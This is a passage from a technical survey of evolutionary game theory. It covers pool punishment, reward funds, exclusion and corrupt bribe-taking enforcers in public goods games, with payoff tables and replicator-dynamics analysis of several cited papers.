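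Pool punishers may also fine non-participants, as well as defectors and cooperators. If each punisher fines them B, a lone non-participant among punishers in the running example earns 1 − 2.8 = −1.8. This stabilizes the pool even when its members would be better off without it. With a fee of 1.5, for example, each punisher earns 0.5, half of what they would earn by staying out if there were no fines, but anyone who leaves alone earns −1.8.

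Free exit also protects people against pools that defectors run. If people can leave and earn 1, a population of antisocial punishers, who earn −0.7 each, breaks up despite its second-order fines. A fine on leavers would keep people in, because they would earn −1.8 by leaving. Rare punishers of either kind cannot keep people in this way, so fines on leavers do not help a pool to start.

Social disapproval can discourage players from opting out even without a fine. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021) compares social norms that assign reputations to cooperators, defectors and non-participants. Cooperation is higher if opting out damages a player's reputation less than defecting does. When players can also punish, reputation and punishment reinforce each other unless the norm gives non-participants a worse reputation than defectors. Such a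 norm discourages opting out, which is how a population gets out of universal defection.

### When non-participants affect those who stay

The models so far assume that non-participants do not affect the public good. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*. Patients who switch to private doctors, for instance, shorten the queues in public hospitals, while an expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group makes it less useful to the others. In their model, each non-participant adds an amount e, which can be negative, to the pot that the participants share.

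Song and colleagues use peer punishment in a finite population and leave the pool version to future work. Groups have five members and c = 1. A fine takes 1 from the defector and 0.3 from the punisher. New strategies appear so rarely that the population settles on one strategy before the next appears. The table shows the share of time the population spends in the most common state when r = 3.

| Income s | Effect e of each non-participant | Most common state |
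|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Punishers, 86% |
| 1 | +1 | Punishers, 88% |
| 1 | −1 | Non-participants, 85% |
| 0.5 | 0 | Punishers, 86% |
| 0.5 | +1 | Defectors, 100% |

With s = 1, helpful non-participants make it easier for punishers to dominate, lowering the multiplication factor they need from 2 to about 1.4. Harmful ones raise it above 3, because they reduce what punishers can earn by returning to the game. With s = 0.5, helpful non-participants make it harder for punishers to dominate. Defectors share in what non-participants add to the pot, so leaving earns no more than defecting, and the population cannot escape from defection unless the income from staying out is high enough. At e = 1, punishers dominate only if that income is above about 0.6. Harmful non-participants make the escape easier at low incomes. At e = −1, punishers can dominate even when the income is negative, down to about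 −0.3.

The obstacle arises before any punisher appears, so it would affect a pool too. I applied the replicator equation to the payoffs in the last row of the table, leaving out the punishers. A single non-participant among defectors earns more than they do, since nobody else is outside to help the defectors. As more people leave, defectors gain more from those outside, until the two strategies earn the same when 36 per cent stay out and 64 per cent defect. Cooperators would earn about 0.1 less than defectors in this mix, and pool punishers less still because of the fee. The population therefore settles there and stops cycling, with everyone earning 0.5 and no one contributing. The finite-population method does not capture this mix, because it assumes that one strategy always replaces the other completely, but neither approach leaves any cooperation in this case.

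## A reward fund that also pays the punishers

Pool punishers usually die out when they are rare because nobody repays their fee. A second fund that rewards contributors to the public good can repay it. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen show in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* that, with such a fund, a very large population can start with a tiny fraction of punishers and reach a state in which everyone punishes.

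### Who pays and who receives

The model adds rewarders, who contribute c to the public good and also pay an amount R into a reward fund before play. An outside source multiplies the fund by r₂. The fund then pays everyone in the group who contributed to the public good. Each cooperator or rewarder gets one share, and each pool punisher gets b shares, where b is greater than 1. Defectors and non-participants get nothing from the fund.

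The extra shares are a bonus for paying into the punishment pool. Without them, rare punishers would receive the same reward as cooperators but still pay the fee, so their frequency would decline by the time-average argument of the last section.

Suppose a player's co-players include C cooperators, P punishers and V rewarders. Apart from the return on the public good, which all participants share equally, the payoffs are:

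| Strategy | Pays | Receives from the reward fund | Loses in fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | c | r₂RV/(1 + C + V + bP) | αBP |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | BP |
| Pool punisher | c + G | b·r₂RV/(C + V + b(P + 1)) | 0 |
| Rewarder | c + R | r₂R(V + 1)/(1 + C + V + bP) | 0 |

Non-participants earn s. The general model also allows a bonus share and a fine for rewarders, but Sasaki, Uchida and Chen assume the two offset each other and leave both out.

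The paper's main example uses N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and s = 1, as before. Each rewarder pays R = 1, the outside source doubles it (r₂ = 2), and punishers get two shares (b = 2). Because everyone shares the pot, the net cost of contributing is k = 0.4. The punishers' fee is 0.1, a seventh of the fee in the running example, and each punisher reduces the payoff of every defector and every cooperator by 0.16.

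The next table gives the payoff in a population that uses a single strategy, and what one newcomer with another strategy would earn there.

| Population | Residents earn | Cooperator | Defector | Rewarder | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defectors | 0 | −0.4 | – | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| All rewarders | 3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | – | 4.57 |
| All cooperators | 2 | – | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| All punishers | 1.9 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.22 | – |

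A lone rewarder can spread among defectors because, as the only contributor in the group, it gets back its whole payment, doubled. Cooperators then replace rewarders, and defectors replace cooperators. Only a population of punishers resists every other strategy.

### The first cycle

Without punishers, a simple argument shows when cooperators, defectors and rewarders cycle. The fund turns each payment of R into r₂R, and all of this goes to contributors. If f is the fraction of contributors who are rewarders, contributors therefore gain an average of R(r₂ − 1)f each from the fund, while defectors save k each. The defectors' share y follows

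dy/dt = y(1 − y)[k − R(r₂ − 1)f].

Defectors decline only when the bracket is negative. Since f cannot exceed 1, this requires

k = c(1 − r/N) < R(r₂ − 1),

which is 0.4 < 1 in the example. If the condition fails, defectors always gain on contributors and the population ends in universal defection.

Among contributors, a rewarder earns R(r₂T − 1) more than a cooperator, where T = (1 − y^N)/(N(1 − y)) is the average fraction of a rewarder's own payment that returns to them. T is close to 1 when defectors are common, because few people share the fund, and falls towards 1/N when nearly everyone contributes. In the example, rewarders do better than cooperators as long as defectors make up more than 64 per cent of the population.

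A population of defectors thus gains rewarders, and once these exceed 40 per cent of contributors, defectors start to decline. As defectors decline, more people share each rewarder's payment, and cooperators overtake rewarders. The fund then shrinks and the defectors return. The population moves in closed loops around a rest point with 64 per cent defectors, 21 per cent cooperators and 14 per cent rewarders. Sasaki and Unemi (2011) had found this cycle in a model without a punishment pool, in *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds*.

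A different model, in *Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games*, gives the same threshold. Players who contribute to one public goods game may enter a second, where they can again contribute or defect. If contributions to the two games are equal, the condition above becomes r₂ > 2 − r/N. With groups of ten and r = 1.8, players who contribute to both games survive if r₂ exceeds 1.82. The population settles into a steady mix at r₂ = 2 and cycles at r₂ = 3.8.

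### From rewards to punishment

A rare punisher who joins the cycle gets two shares of the fund, while a cooperator gets one. At the rest point, this gives the punisher an average of 0.18 more per game, before subtracting the fee of 0.1. Punishers therefore grow slowly, at a rate of 0.08, and take about 55 units of time to increase a hundredfold.

Growth speeds up as fines accumulate. Cooperators lose an average of 0.64z to fines, where z is the punishers' share of the population. Once z exceeds 16 per cent, the fines alone cost a cooperator more than the fee. Rewarders are not fined, and cooperators fall behind them too. In the simulations, cooperators typically disappear first.

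This leaves defectors, punishers and rewarders, which do not form a lasting mix because paths move away from the rest point between them towards the edges of their triangle. If defectors take over almost completely, rewarders can spread again. Punishers do better than rewarders in every mix of the two, because they receive two shares of the reward fund and contribute nothing to it. Once punishers pass 78 per cent, fines keep defectors down even without rewards, and the population ends up with only punishers.

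Sasaki, Uchida and Chen start one simulation with 40 per cent cooperators, 30 per cent defectors, 30 per cent rewarders and 0.01 per cent punishers, and the punishers eventually take over. Punishers also take over when they start at 0.001 per cent and rewarders start anywhere between 10 and 50 per cent. Without a reward fund, punishers need a far larger starting share under the same fines and fee. In an optional game that begins with a quarter cooperators and a quarter defectors, punishers win if they start at 25.98 per cent and die out if they start at 25.97 per cent.

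The payoff in the last stage falls from 3 in a population of rewarders to 1.9 in a population of punishers. The loss of the sponsor's money, which stops when nobody pays into the reward fund, accounts for 1 of this drop, and the punishment fee accounts for the other 0.1. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen compare the fund to subsidies for green cars, which often have an expiry condition.

The final state lasts if the pool can deter each possible newcomer. The conditions on cooperators, defectors and non-participants are the same as in the earlier games, and all three hold here. A lone cooperator would lose 0.64 in fines to save a fee of 0.1, a lone defector would lose 0.64 to save 0.5, and a non-participant would earn 1 while punishers earn 1.9. Rewarders add a fourth condition, because the pool does not fine them:

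R[1 − r₂/(1 + b(N − 1))] > G.

The left-hand side is what a lone rewarder among punishers loses by paying into the reward fund, which is 0.78 in the example. If the punishment fee were higher, punishers could save money by paying into the reward fund instead, and the punishment pool would lose its members.

### When people can stay out

The optional game starts from the cycle of cooperators, defectors and non-participants, with rewarders and punishers both very rare. Rewarders have to enter first, even though a rewarder earns 1 less than a cooperator in the same group. Both receive the same share of the fund, but only the rewarder has contributed to it.

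They can still earn more on average, through the same Simpson's paradox that Hauert and colleagues described for cooperators in small groups. Take twelve rewarders in a population with 1,000 cooperators. Three of the rewarders play in groups where nobody else contributes, five in groups with one cooperator, and four in groups with two. Their gains and losses from the reward fund are:

| Rewarders | Cooperators in the group | Net gain per rewarder | Gain per cooperator |
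|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +1 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

The twelve rewarders gain 1.67 in total, or 0.14 each. The thirteen cooperators who meet a rewarder gain 10.33 in total, but the other 987 gain nothing, so the average cooperator gains only 0.01. Rewarders do better on average because each one's group always includes at least one rewarder, themselves.

These proportions are close to those at the rest point of the cycle, where 46 per cent of players stay out and a rare rewarder earns 0.13 more than a cooperator. This advantage depends on small groups and a generous match. For a rewarder to earn more than a cooperator at this rest point, r₂ must exceed about 1.76, whereas the first cycle in the compulsory game requires only 1.4.

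As rewarders spread, the sponsor's money raises what participants earn, while non-participants still earn 1. According to Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, rewarders therefore displace non-participants, and the population moves to the cycle of cooperators, defectors and rewarders, which punishers can enter as before. The displacement works only if that cycle swings widely. At its rest point everyone earns about 0.85, less than non-participants earn, so non-participants could return. When the cycle swings more widely, defectors make up a smaller share of the population on average, and the average payoff rises, up to about 1.5.

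### How generous the match and the bonus must be

The transition begins with a rewarder who pays 1 and gets 2 back. Other models rule this out. *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2015), for example, returns only the original payment when a fund has a single payer, so that a lone player cannot reward himself. Each rewarder in the table is the only payer in the group. Under that rule, the three who play without cooperators would gain nothing, the other nine would share their refund with cooperators, and the twelve together would lose 5.17. A lone rewarder among defectors would earn −0.4 and die out. The transition therefore requires a sponsor willing to match a payment that benefits only the donor.

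Peer rewards lack this route. In *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, players see who contributed, then choose whom to reward and pay for each person they reward. None of that money returns to them directly, so their incentive to reward has to come from the effect on their reputation.

A reward fund can also establish lasting cooperation without any punishment. *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) studies goods that a group obtains in full only if enough members contribute, so cooperation sustains itself once it is common. One volunteer can start the fund if R(r₂ − 1) > c, for example with R = c = 0.1 and r₂ = 2.5. Cooperators later replace the rewarders, but by then the population has passed the tipping point and contributions continue. The ordinary public goods game has no such tipping point,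 so the punishers must take over for cooperation to last.

The punishers' fee also has to be small. At the rest point of the first cycle, a punisher's double share covers a fee of up to 0.18. Larger payments into the fund do not raise this limit, because fewer people then become rewarders and the total paid out per contributor stays the same. A higher multiplier raises the limit only slightly, to 0.22 at r₂ = 3, and the limit stays below 0.27 as long as r₂ is below the group size of 5.

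With the running example's fee of 0.7, a punisher would need about 60 shares for each share a cooperator gets if r₂ = 2, and about nine if r₂ = 3. With the fee of 0.1, about one and a half shares are enough. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen find the same qualitative outcome for other group sizes, for public goods with rising or falling returns and for fixed fines, as long as the punishers' bonus is large enough. Their result therefore applies best when the fee is low and the sponsor is generous.

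The fund must also keep defectors out. Szolnoki and Perc let defectors run their own reward fund, with the same payments and multiplier. Players who pay into either fund do better than those who pay into neither, so rewarding cooperators end up competing with rewarding defectors. If a well-mixed population starts with half of each, the defectors win whenever r is below the group size, however large r₂ is. Cooperators can win only if they start in the majority.

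Larger rewards do not help a minority of cooperators in this situation. A lone rewarding cooperator has nobody to share a fund with, while the defectors collect from theirs, so a higher reward puts the cooperator further behind. *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* uses the same kind of fund, which pays nothing to a lone payer, and finds that larger funds help established cooperators but keep rare ones from spreading.

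### Fines or permanent subsidies

Rewards allow punishers to spread, but punishers remain common only if there is also a second-order fine. Without it, a cooperator among punishers would earn 2 while each punisher earns 1.9. The population then approaches a heteroclinic cycle through cooperators, defectors, rewarders and punishers, in which punishers become common for a while and disappear again. If people can opt out of the game, the cycle includes all five strategies, and almost nobody takes part for long periods.

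In the example, the fine on cooperators must be at least 16 per cent of the fine on defectors. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen assume this fine from the start and say that their model does not explain how people first came to regard those who skip the fee as offenders. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* also concludes that no system with only first-order incentives can maintain cooperation. First-order incentives reward or fine people for what they contribute, but not for whether they help provide the incentives.

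A permanent subsidy can replace the second-order fine. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a very large population of cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders playing a two-player game. Players pay for the punishments and rewards they give, and an outside institution can add a fixed amount to the payoff of any strategy. Punishers in this model pay nothing when there are no defectors, so any subsidy that only they receive makes them replace cooperators.

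With a subsidy of 1/12, a population of punishers is stable, but so is universal defection. In the payoffs that Nguyen and colleagues use for their simulations, defectors earn 1 from each other, while a lone punisher among them earns nothing and also pays the cost of punishing. The subsidy would have to exceed 1 plus that cost before punishers could spread among defectors. The reward fund of Sasaki, Uchida and Chen avoids this problem because rewarders break up universal defection first. But the fund disappears along with the rewarders, so it cannot protect the punishers afterwards.

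An institution that pays for both rewards and fines out of one budget, as in *First carrot, then stick*, also has a reason to reward first and punish later. Suppose it has 1 to spend on a group of five. If only one member contributes, the institution can give that member the whole 1, whereas a fine spread over the four defectors would take only 0.25 from each. If four members contribute, each would receive only 0.25, but the lone defector would lose 1. Unlike the players' reward fund, the institution does not depend on volunteers, so free riding on the payments cannot remove the incentives at either stage.

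## Punishers who take bribes

In the last section, a sponsor temporarily covered the punishers' fee. Corrupt punishers can instead cover it with bribes from defectors. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*, Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019) add bribery to the compulsory game in which the pool fines only defectors. Without bribes, cooperators replace the punishers and everyone ends up defecting. With bribes, they conclude, cooperation can survive, either in a steady mix of the three strategies or in a cycle through them.

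### How bribes cover the fee

A defector offers a bribe with probability q and a punisher accepts one with probability p, so a bribe changes hands between a given defector and punisher with probability pq. The defector then pays h, the punisher receives b, and there is no fine. Otherwise the defector pays a fine B, which is at least h. Punishers still pay c and G before play, and the whole group shares the pot, so k = c(1 − r/N).

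On average, each punisher in the group costs a defector

L = (1 − pq)B + pqh,

and each defector in the group earns a punisher

E = pqb.

The payoff gaps become

Cooperator minus defector: −k + (N − 1)Lz

Punisher minus cooperator: −G + (N − 1)Ey

Punisher minus defector: −k − G + (N − 1)(Ey + Lz)

Without bribes, punishers always earned G less than cooperators. With bribes, they earn more whenever defectors are common enough for the bribes to exceed the fee G. A lone punisher among defectors may even earn more than the defectors, because every co-player might pay a bribe.

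All three strategies earn the same when the first two gaps are zero. This gives a rest point with the shares

y* = G/(pq(N − 1)b) for defectors,

z* = k/((N − 1)[(1 − pq)B + pqh]) for punishers,

and cooperators as the remainder, provided that y* and z* add up to less than 1. The fine does not appear in the defectors' share. A heavier fine makes punishers rarer at this rest point and leaves the number of defectors as it was.

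### When the mix lasts

The two eigenvalues at the rest point have a positive product, and their sum is (N − 1)(L − E)y*z*. Its stability therefore depends only on whether a defector's average loss L is larger than a punisher's average income E, that is, on the sign of

(1 − pq)B + pqh − pqb.

If this is negative, the population settles at the rest point, and if it is zero, the population circles the rest point in closed loops. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki prove that the loops are closed by finding a quantity that stays constant along each path. A simple form of it is the product of the three shares, each raised to the power of its value at the rest point.

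If the expression is positive, the population spirals away from the rest point. When (N − 1)E is below k + G, bribes do not cover what a lone punisher spends, so universal defection is stable and the population ends there. When (N − 1)E is above k + G, punishers can invade defectors, and the population approaches a heteroclinic cycle between the corners, in which defectors replace cooperators, punishers replace defectors and cooperators replace punishers.

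The simulations in the paper use N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and G = B = 0.5, and vary only the bribes:

| pq | Defector pays h | Punisher receives b | L | E | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.64 | Steady mix: 25% cooperators, 20% defectors, 56% punishers |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Closed loops around 44% cooperators, 31% defectors, 25% punishers |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.32 | Attracting heteroclinic cycle |
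| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Universal defection |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Steady mix: 18% defectors, 82% punishers |

In the last row, defectors lose so little that cooperators cannot compete with them at any share of punishers. Cooperators disappear, and the only contributors left are punishers who take bribes.

### A cycle worked through

For example, if N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, G = 0.4, B = 1, p = q = 0.8 and b = h = 0.9, then pq = 0.64 and k = 0.4. A defector loses L = 0.936 per punisher, and a punisher earns E = 0.576 per defector. The rest point has 17 per cent defectors, 11 per cent punishers and 72 per cent cooperators. It is unstable because L exceeds E. Near it, the population cycles about once every 19 units of time, and each cycle is about 28 per cent wider than the last.

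To find out whether the paths approach the cycle along the edges, we compare the rate at which the dying strategy shrinks at each corner with the rate at which the next strategy grows there.

| Nearly everyone is a | Dying out | Growing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Punishers, at 0.4 | Defectors, at 0.4 | 1 |
| Defector | Cooperators, at 0.4 | Punishers, at 1.504 | 0.27 |
| Punisher | Defectors, at 2.944 | Cooperators, at 0.4 | 7.36 |

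The cycle attracts nearby paths if the product of the ratios is above 1. Here it is 1.96. In general, the product is

[(N − 1)L − k − G]/[(N − 1)E − k − G],

which exceeds 1 exactly when L exceeds E. *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (2026) applies the same test to a cycle with four corners and warns that it covers only paths that start close to the cycle, since a stable rest point elsewhere could attract the others. In the bribery game the only interior rest point is unstable whenever the cycle attracts.

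The product also measures how fast the cycle slows down, because each visit to a corner lasts about 1.96 times as long as the previous visit to that corner. If the population spends 23 units of time near the cooperators' corner, punishers, who shrink at a rate of 0.4, fall to about one in ten thousand. Defectors then dominate for about 6 units and punishers for another 6, by which time defectors have fallen to about one in 66 million. Defectors need 45 units to recover. Cooperators dominate again during that time, and punishers become as rare as the defectors were. The next visit to the cooperators' corner lasts 88 units.

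### Does cooperation survive?

The claim rests partly on the steady mixes, and both of those in the paper's simulations rely on bribes that are worth more to the punisher than the defector pays. The defector pays 0.1 and the punisher receives 0.8. In the first row of the table, this difference accounts for about a sixth of the average payoff of 1.53. A favour can be worth more to the recipient than what the giver gives up, as when an official's relative gets a job, but the paper doesn't justify an eightfold gain.

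If punishers receive exactly what defectors pay, then b = h and

L − E = (1 − pq)B,

which is never negative. Stable coexistence is then impossible. The population moves in closed loops if every defector bribes and every punisher accepts, and otherwise it ends in the heteroclinic cycle or in universal defection. If punishers receive less than defectors pay, because a middleman takes a cut or the parties spend money on secrecy, even the closed loops disappear.

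Copying would also tend to raise p and q, although the model holds them fixed. A punisher who accepts bribes earns more than one who refuses them, and a defector who offers a bribe never loses more than one who does not. With b = h, this would move the population towards p = q = 1 and the closed loops. The second row of the table shows this case of complete corruption. Over a full loop the shares average out to those at the rest point, so on average 69 per cent of players contribute and each player earns 1.25 a game. Each bribe replaces a fine of 0.5 with a payment of 0.4 to the punisher, so defectors still face a substantial penalty.

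However, nothing returns a population to its old loop after a disturbance, so chance will eventually carry a finite population to an edge of the triangle. A population on the heteroclinic cycle gets there much faster. With a million players, the cycle in the example would lose a strategy within about a round once a share had fallen to one in ten thousand. Defectors would probably disappear first. Cooperators would then replace the punishers and have no protection against the next defector. Errors that kept reintroducing all three strategies would prevent this outcome. The cycle preserves cooperation only in the sense that no strategy ever quite disappears in the replicator equation itself.

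Bribes do let the first punishers survive among defectors, which they could not do in earlier sections. In the example, a lone punisher among defectors earns 1.5 more than they do. Suppose the pool also fines cooperators half as much as defectors, and cooperators cannot bribe their way out. The rest point and the cycle then disappear, and punishers take over from every mix that contains all three strategies. Once they have, no defectors are left to pay bribes, and the second-order fine alone keeps people paying the fee. Bribes would then have served only to get the punishers established. This depends on punishers still fining cooperators while taking bribes from defectors.

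### When enforcers can become honest again

Sigmund and colleagues had left open who keeps the punishers honest. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa, Sigmund and colleagues, 2019) treats the enforcers, or umpires, as a separate population whose members copy one another. Two players each pay an umpire a fee of 0.2, and each can then pay 0.5 to give the other 1. An honest umpire fines a defector 2, while a corrupt one takes a bribe of 0.2 instead. A player can pay 0.1 to learn which kind of umpire it is, and leave if it is not the kind they want.

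When umpires are honest, cooperators who skip the check do best, because they save its cost. Corrupt umpires can then spread unnoticed. Defection spreads with them, and the players end up as 75 per cent cooperators who check and 25 per cent defectors who don't. A corrupt umpire's game now goes ahead only if both players are defectors, which happens in one pair out of sixteen, so the expected income is 0.05 per pair, against 0.4 for an honest umpire. Honest umpires therefore return, and cooperators stop checking again.

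If players and umpires rarely experiment, these swings continue indefinitely, and with ten umpires, honest ones outnumber corrupt ones by about 2.5 to 1 in the long run. In larger populations, or with more experimenting, the swings can settle to a constant level of corruption. Lee and colleagues therefore regard corruption as endemic and cheap information about officials as the main way to reduce it. Information works in their model because people can withhold the fee, but in the pool game a punisher's income from bribes doesn't depend on anyone's trust.

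A society can also deter corruption by penalizing officials who take bribes. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) considers an institution that uses taxes to pay members for judging people's reputations. Defectors who evade the tax may bribe a member to give them a good reputation. If the penalty for accepting were losing the salary, for example, a higher salary would raise the smallest bribe worth taking.

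*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) uses "corruption" differently, to describe punishers who defect themselves and go unpunished. Earlier theory had shown that such punishers may sustain cooperation among everyone else. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin find that small payments from cooperators to punishers can displace corrupt punishers and spread punishment by people who do contribute, which leaves the society better off. These payments, made by those who benefit from enforcement, thus play the role that bribes play in the pool game.

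### Stronger punishment and larger bribes

Heavier fines help an honest pool deter defectors, but not players who buy protection. In *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society*, Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2014) study 100 players in groups of five, with second-order fines and the option to stay out. They add corruptors, who contribute nothing and pay the authority 0.35, half the punishers' fee. A pool punisher spends 1.7 on the fee and contribution together. The bribe exempts corruptors from the pool's fines, however large. In the 2013 preprint's payoff formulas, none of the bribe goes to the punishers, so it does not help cover their fee.

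With light pool fines, the population consists of peer punishers about 93 per cent of the time, because peer punishers fine corruptors too. The pool also fines peer punishers, because they have not paid into it. Once the fine exceeds about 17 (25 times the fee), even a single pool punisher makes paying the fee cheaper on average than risking the fine. Peer punishers then give way to pool punishers, who have no defence against corruptors. With extremely heavy fines, the long-run shares are 35 per cent pool punishers, 20 per cent non-participants, 19 per cent corruptors and 11 per cent defectors.

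Abdallah and colleagues then allow hybrid punishers, who pay into the pool and also fine free riders directly. A corruptor among hybrids saves 1.35 but loses 2.8 in peer fines, so corruption is a net loss, and hybrids dominate the population about 96 per cent of the time even under heavy pool fines. As with peer punishment, a pool punisher who leaves the fining to others earns as much as a hybrid when there is nobody to fine, so hybrids can decline by chance until corruptors return. The paper compares duties such as jury service, which many states enforce with fines, to a rule against leaving the fining to others.

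*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) recounts an experiment by Muthukrishna, Francois, Pourahmadi and Henrich in which 274 people in Canada played in groups of four to seven. In each round a randomly chosen leader could spend a fixed tax on punishing players. In the bribery version, players could also offer the leader money, and the leader chose for each player whether to take the offer, punish or do nothing. Average contributions were 25 per cent lower than in the version without bribes. Leaders whose punishments were three times as strong had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe.

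Unlike the punishers in Liu, Chen and Szolnoki's model, these leaders could punish people for failing to bribe them. A leader gets only a fraction of each point that a player contributes to the public good but keeps all of a bribe. The game also funds punishment through compulsory taxes, so leaders do not need bribes to survive as punishers, and bribes therefore brought no benefit to offset the harm.

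Showing players what leaders did raised contributions when leaders were strong or the public good was productive, though not to the level reached without bribery. When leaders were weak and returns were low, showing only the leaders' own contributions lowered contributions, and showing everything leaders did had no effect. Muthukrishna suggests that transparency in that setting mainly reveals how few people contribute.

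*Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022) applies the replicator equation to a similar bribery game in which both cooperators and defectors can offer bribes. Whether corruption lowers contributions depends on which group bribes more. The model has at most one mixed rest point, which is unstable, so bribes do not produce a lasting mixture of strategies, although they can when punishers are a separate strategy.

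Corrupt enforcers look better when compared with no enforcement at all. In the laboratory study *Corrupt police*, officers could fine people who broke a rule or extort bribes from anyone. Crime was still substantially lower than without police, because officers targeted rule-breakers and demanded bribes in place of fines.

Ling, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised cooperation on interdependent public goods games*, find a similar effect in simulations of players on a grid, where each group has its own referee. Fair referees earn a fixed 0.5 and take a fifth of each defector's return from the pot, while corrupt ones collect a bribe from every defector. Without referees, cooperators survive only if r is above about 3.74. A bribe of 0.2 lowers this threshold to 2.7, and a bribe of 0.4 lowers it to 2.2. Larger bribes cost defectors more, and as defectors become rarer, the corrupt referees'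 income falls below the fixed wage. With a bribe of 0.2, a referee needs at least three defectors in a group of five to gain from corruption.

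## Pools that exclude defectors instead of fining them

Bribes kept punishers in the population because each defector brought them some income. Excluding defectors from the shared benefit can also keep punishers in the population, without corruption, because the defectors' share goes to the contributors, including those who pay for the pool. In these models, nobody receives the money that defectors lose to fines.

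Suppose a group has one pool member, two cooperators and two defectors, and plays the game in which everyone shares the pot, with N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. The pool member and the cooperators each contribute 1, and multiplying their contributions by r gives a pot of 9. The pool costs its member 0.5 and can either fine each defector 0.4 or exclude both.

| | No pool | Pool fines | Pool excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
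| Cooperator | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Defector | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Pool member | – | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The fine does nothing for the contributors, while exclusion raises each contributor's share of the pot from 1.8 to 3.

Excluding defectors instead of fining them matters most to a lone pool member among four defectors. With fines, the member gets back 0.6 from the pot and ends up with −0.9, but with exclusion the member keeps all 3 and earns 1.5, while defectors in other groups earn nothing. Pool members can therefore invade a population of defectors if they pay less than c(r − 1) for the pool, which is 2 here. In the compulsory game, pool punishers needed rewards or bribes to do this.

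Sasaki and Uchida call exclusion a "self-serving" form of punishment for this reason. In their model, excluders act individually and pay for each defector they exclude, so a lone excluder among defectors pays N − 1 times. The cost per exclusion must therefore be below c(r − 1)/(N − 1), which is 0.5 in groups of five and 0.22 in groups of ten. A pool with a fixed fee avoids this problem because the fee does not rise with the number of defectors.

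### From fines to exclusion

In the 2018 model of Liu and colleagues, the pool uses both sanctions. It fines defectors when a group has few of them and excludes them when their number reaches a threshold T. Their example is an environmental agency that fines a few illegal polluters but makes them suspend operations when there are many. Pool members pay a monitoring cost τ to count the defectors, plus G if the pool fines or δ if it excludes. If a player's co-players include Y defectors and Z pool members, the payoffs are:

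| Strategy | Y below T: fines | Y at least T: exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | rc(N − Y)/N − c | rc − c |
| Defector | rc(N − 1 − Y)/N − BZ | 0 |
| Pool member | rc(N − Y)/N − c − G − τ | rc − c − δ − τ |

Cooperators and defectors in groups without a pool member always get the payoffs in the middle column, with Z = 0.

Liu and colleagues use N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, B = G = δ = 0.4 and τ = 0.1. The outcome depends on T. Setting the three average payoffs equal gives the shares at each rest point:

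| T | Cooperators | Defectors | Pool members | Average payoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | Universal defection |
| 4 | 7% | 68% | 25% | 0.38 | Stable mix |
| 3 | 34% | 52% | 15% | 0.91 | Stable mix |
| 2 | 53% | 37% | 10% | 1.28 | Stable mix |
| 1 | 67% | 26% | 7% | 1.50 | Stable mix |
| 0 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 1.50 | Closed loops around this mix |

At T = 5 the pool never excludes anyone. Its members earn 0.5 less than cooperators in every mix, and defectors win, as in the fines-only game. At lower thresholds,

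Pool member minus cooperator: −0.5 + 0.6D,

where D is the average number of defectors among a player's co-players, counting only groups with at least T defectors and no other pool member. In those groups, joining the pool makes the difference between sharing with the defectors and excluding them. In all other groups, a cooperator gets the same share of the pot without paying the fee. D is large when defectors are common and close to zero when the pool is large, so people join the pool when there are many defectors and leave it when it has enough members.

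### Why exclusion alone leads to closed loops

At T = 0 the gaps are

Cooperator minus defector: 2 − 2.4(1 − z)⁴

Pool member minus cooperator: −0.5 + 2.4y(1 − z)³

Cooperators do better than defectors once pool members exceed 4.5 per cent of the population, because one player in six then has a pool member among the four co-players. Let u be the share of cooperators among people outside the pool. The equations become

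du/dt = u(1 − u)[2 − 2.4(1 − z)⁴],

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1.5 − 2u).

The second equation is simple because exclusion redistributes the pot without destroying any of it. Each cooperator adds 2 to the group's total, whoever receives it. Pool members always earn 1.5, so outsiders earn 2u on average. The pool therefore grows while fewer than three quarters of them cooperate and shrinks when more do.

Each bracket depends only on the other variable, so the method from the optional game again gives a quantity that stays constant along each path:

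H = −1.5 ln u − 0.5 ln(1 − u) − 0.4 ln z − 2 ln(1 − z) + 7.2z − 3.6z² + 0.8z³.

H is lowest at the rest point and rises without limit towards the edges of the triangle, so the paths are closed, like contour lines around the bottom of a bowl. Small loops take about 17 time units. Over a loop, everyone earns 1.5 on average, the same as pool members always earn.

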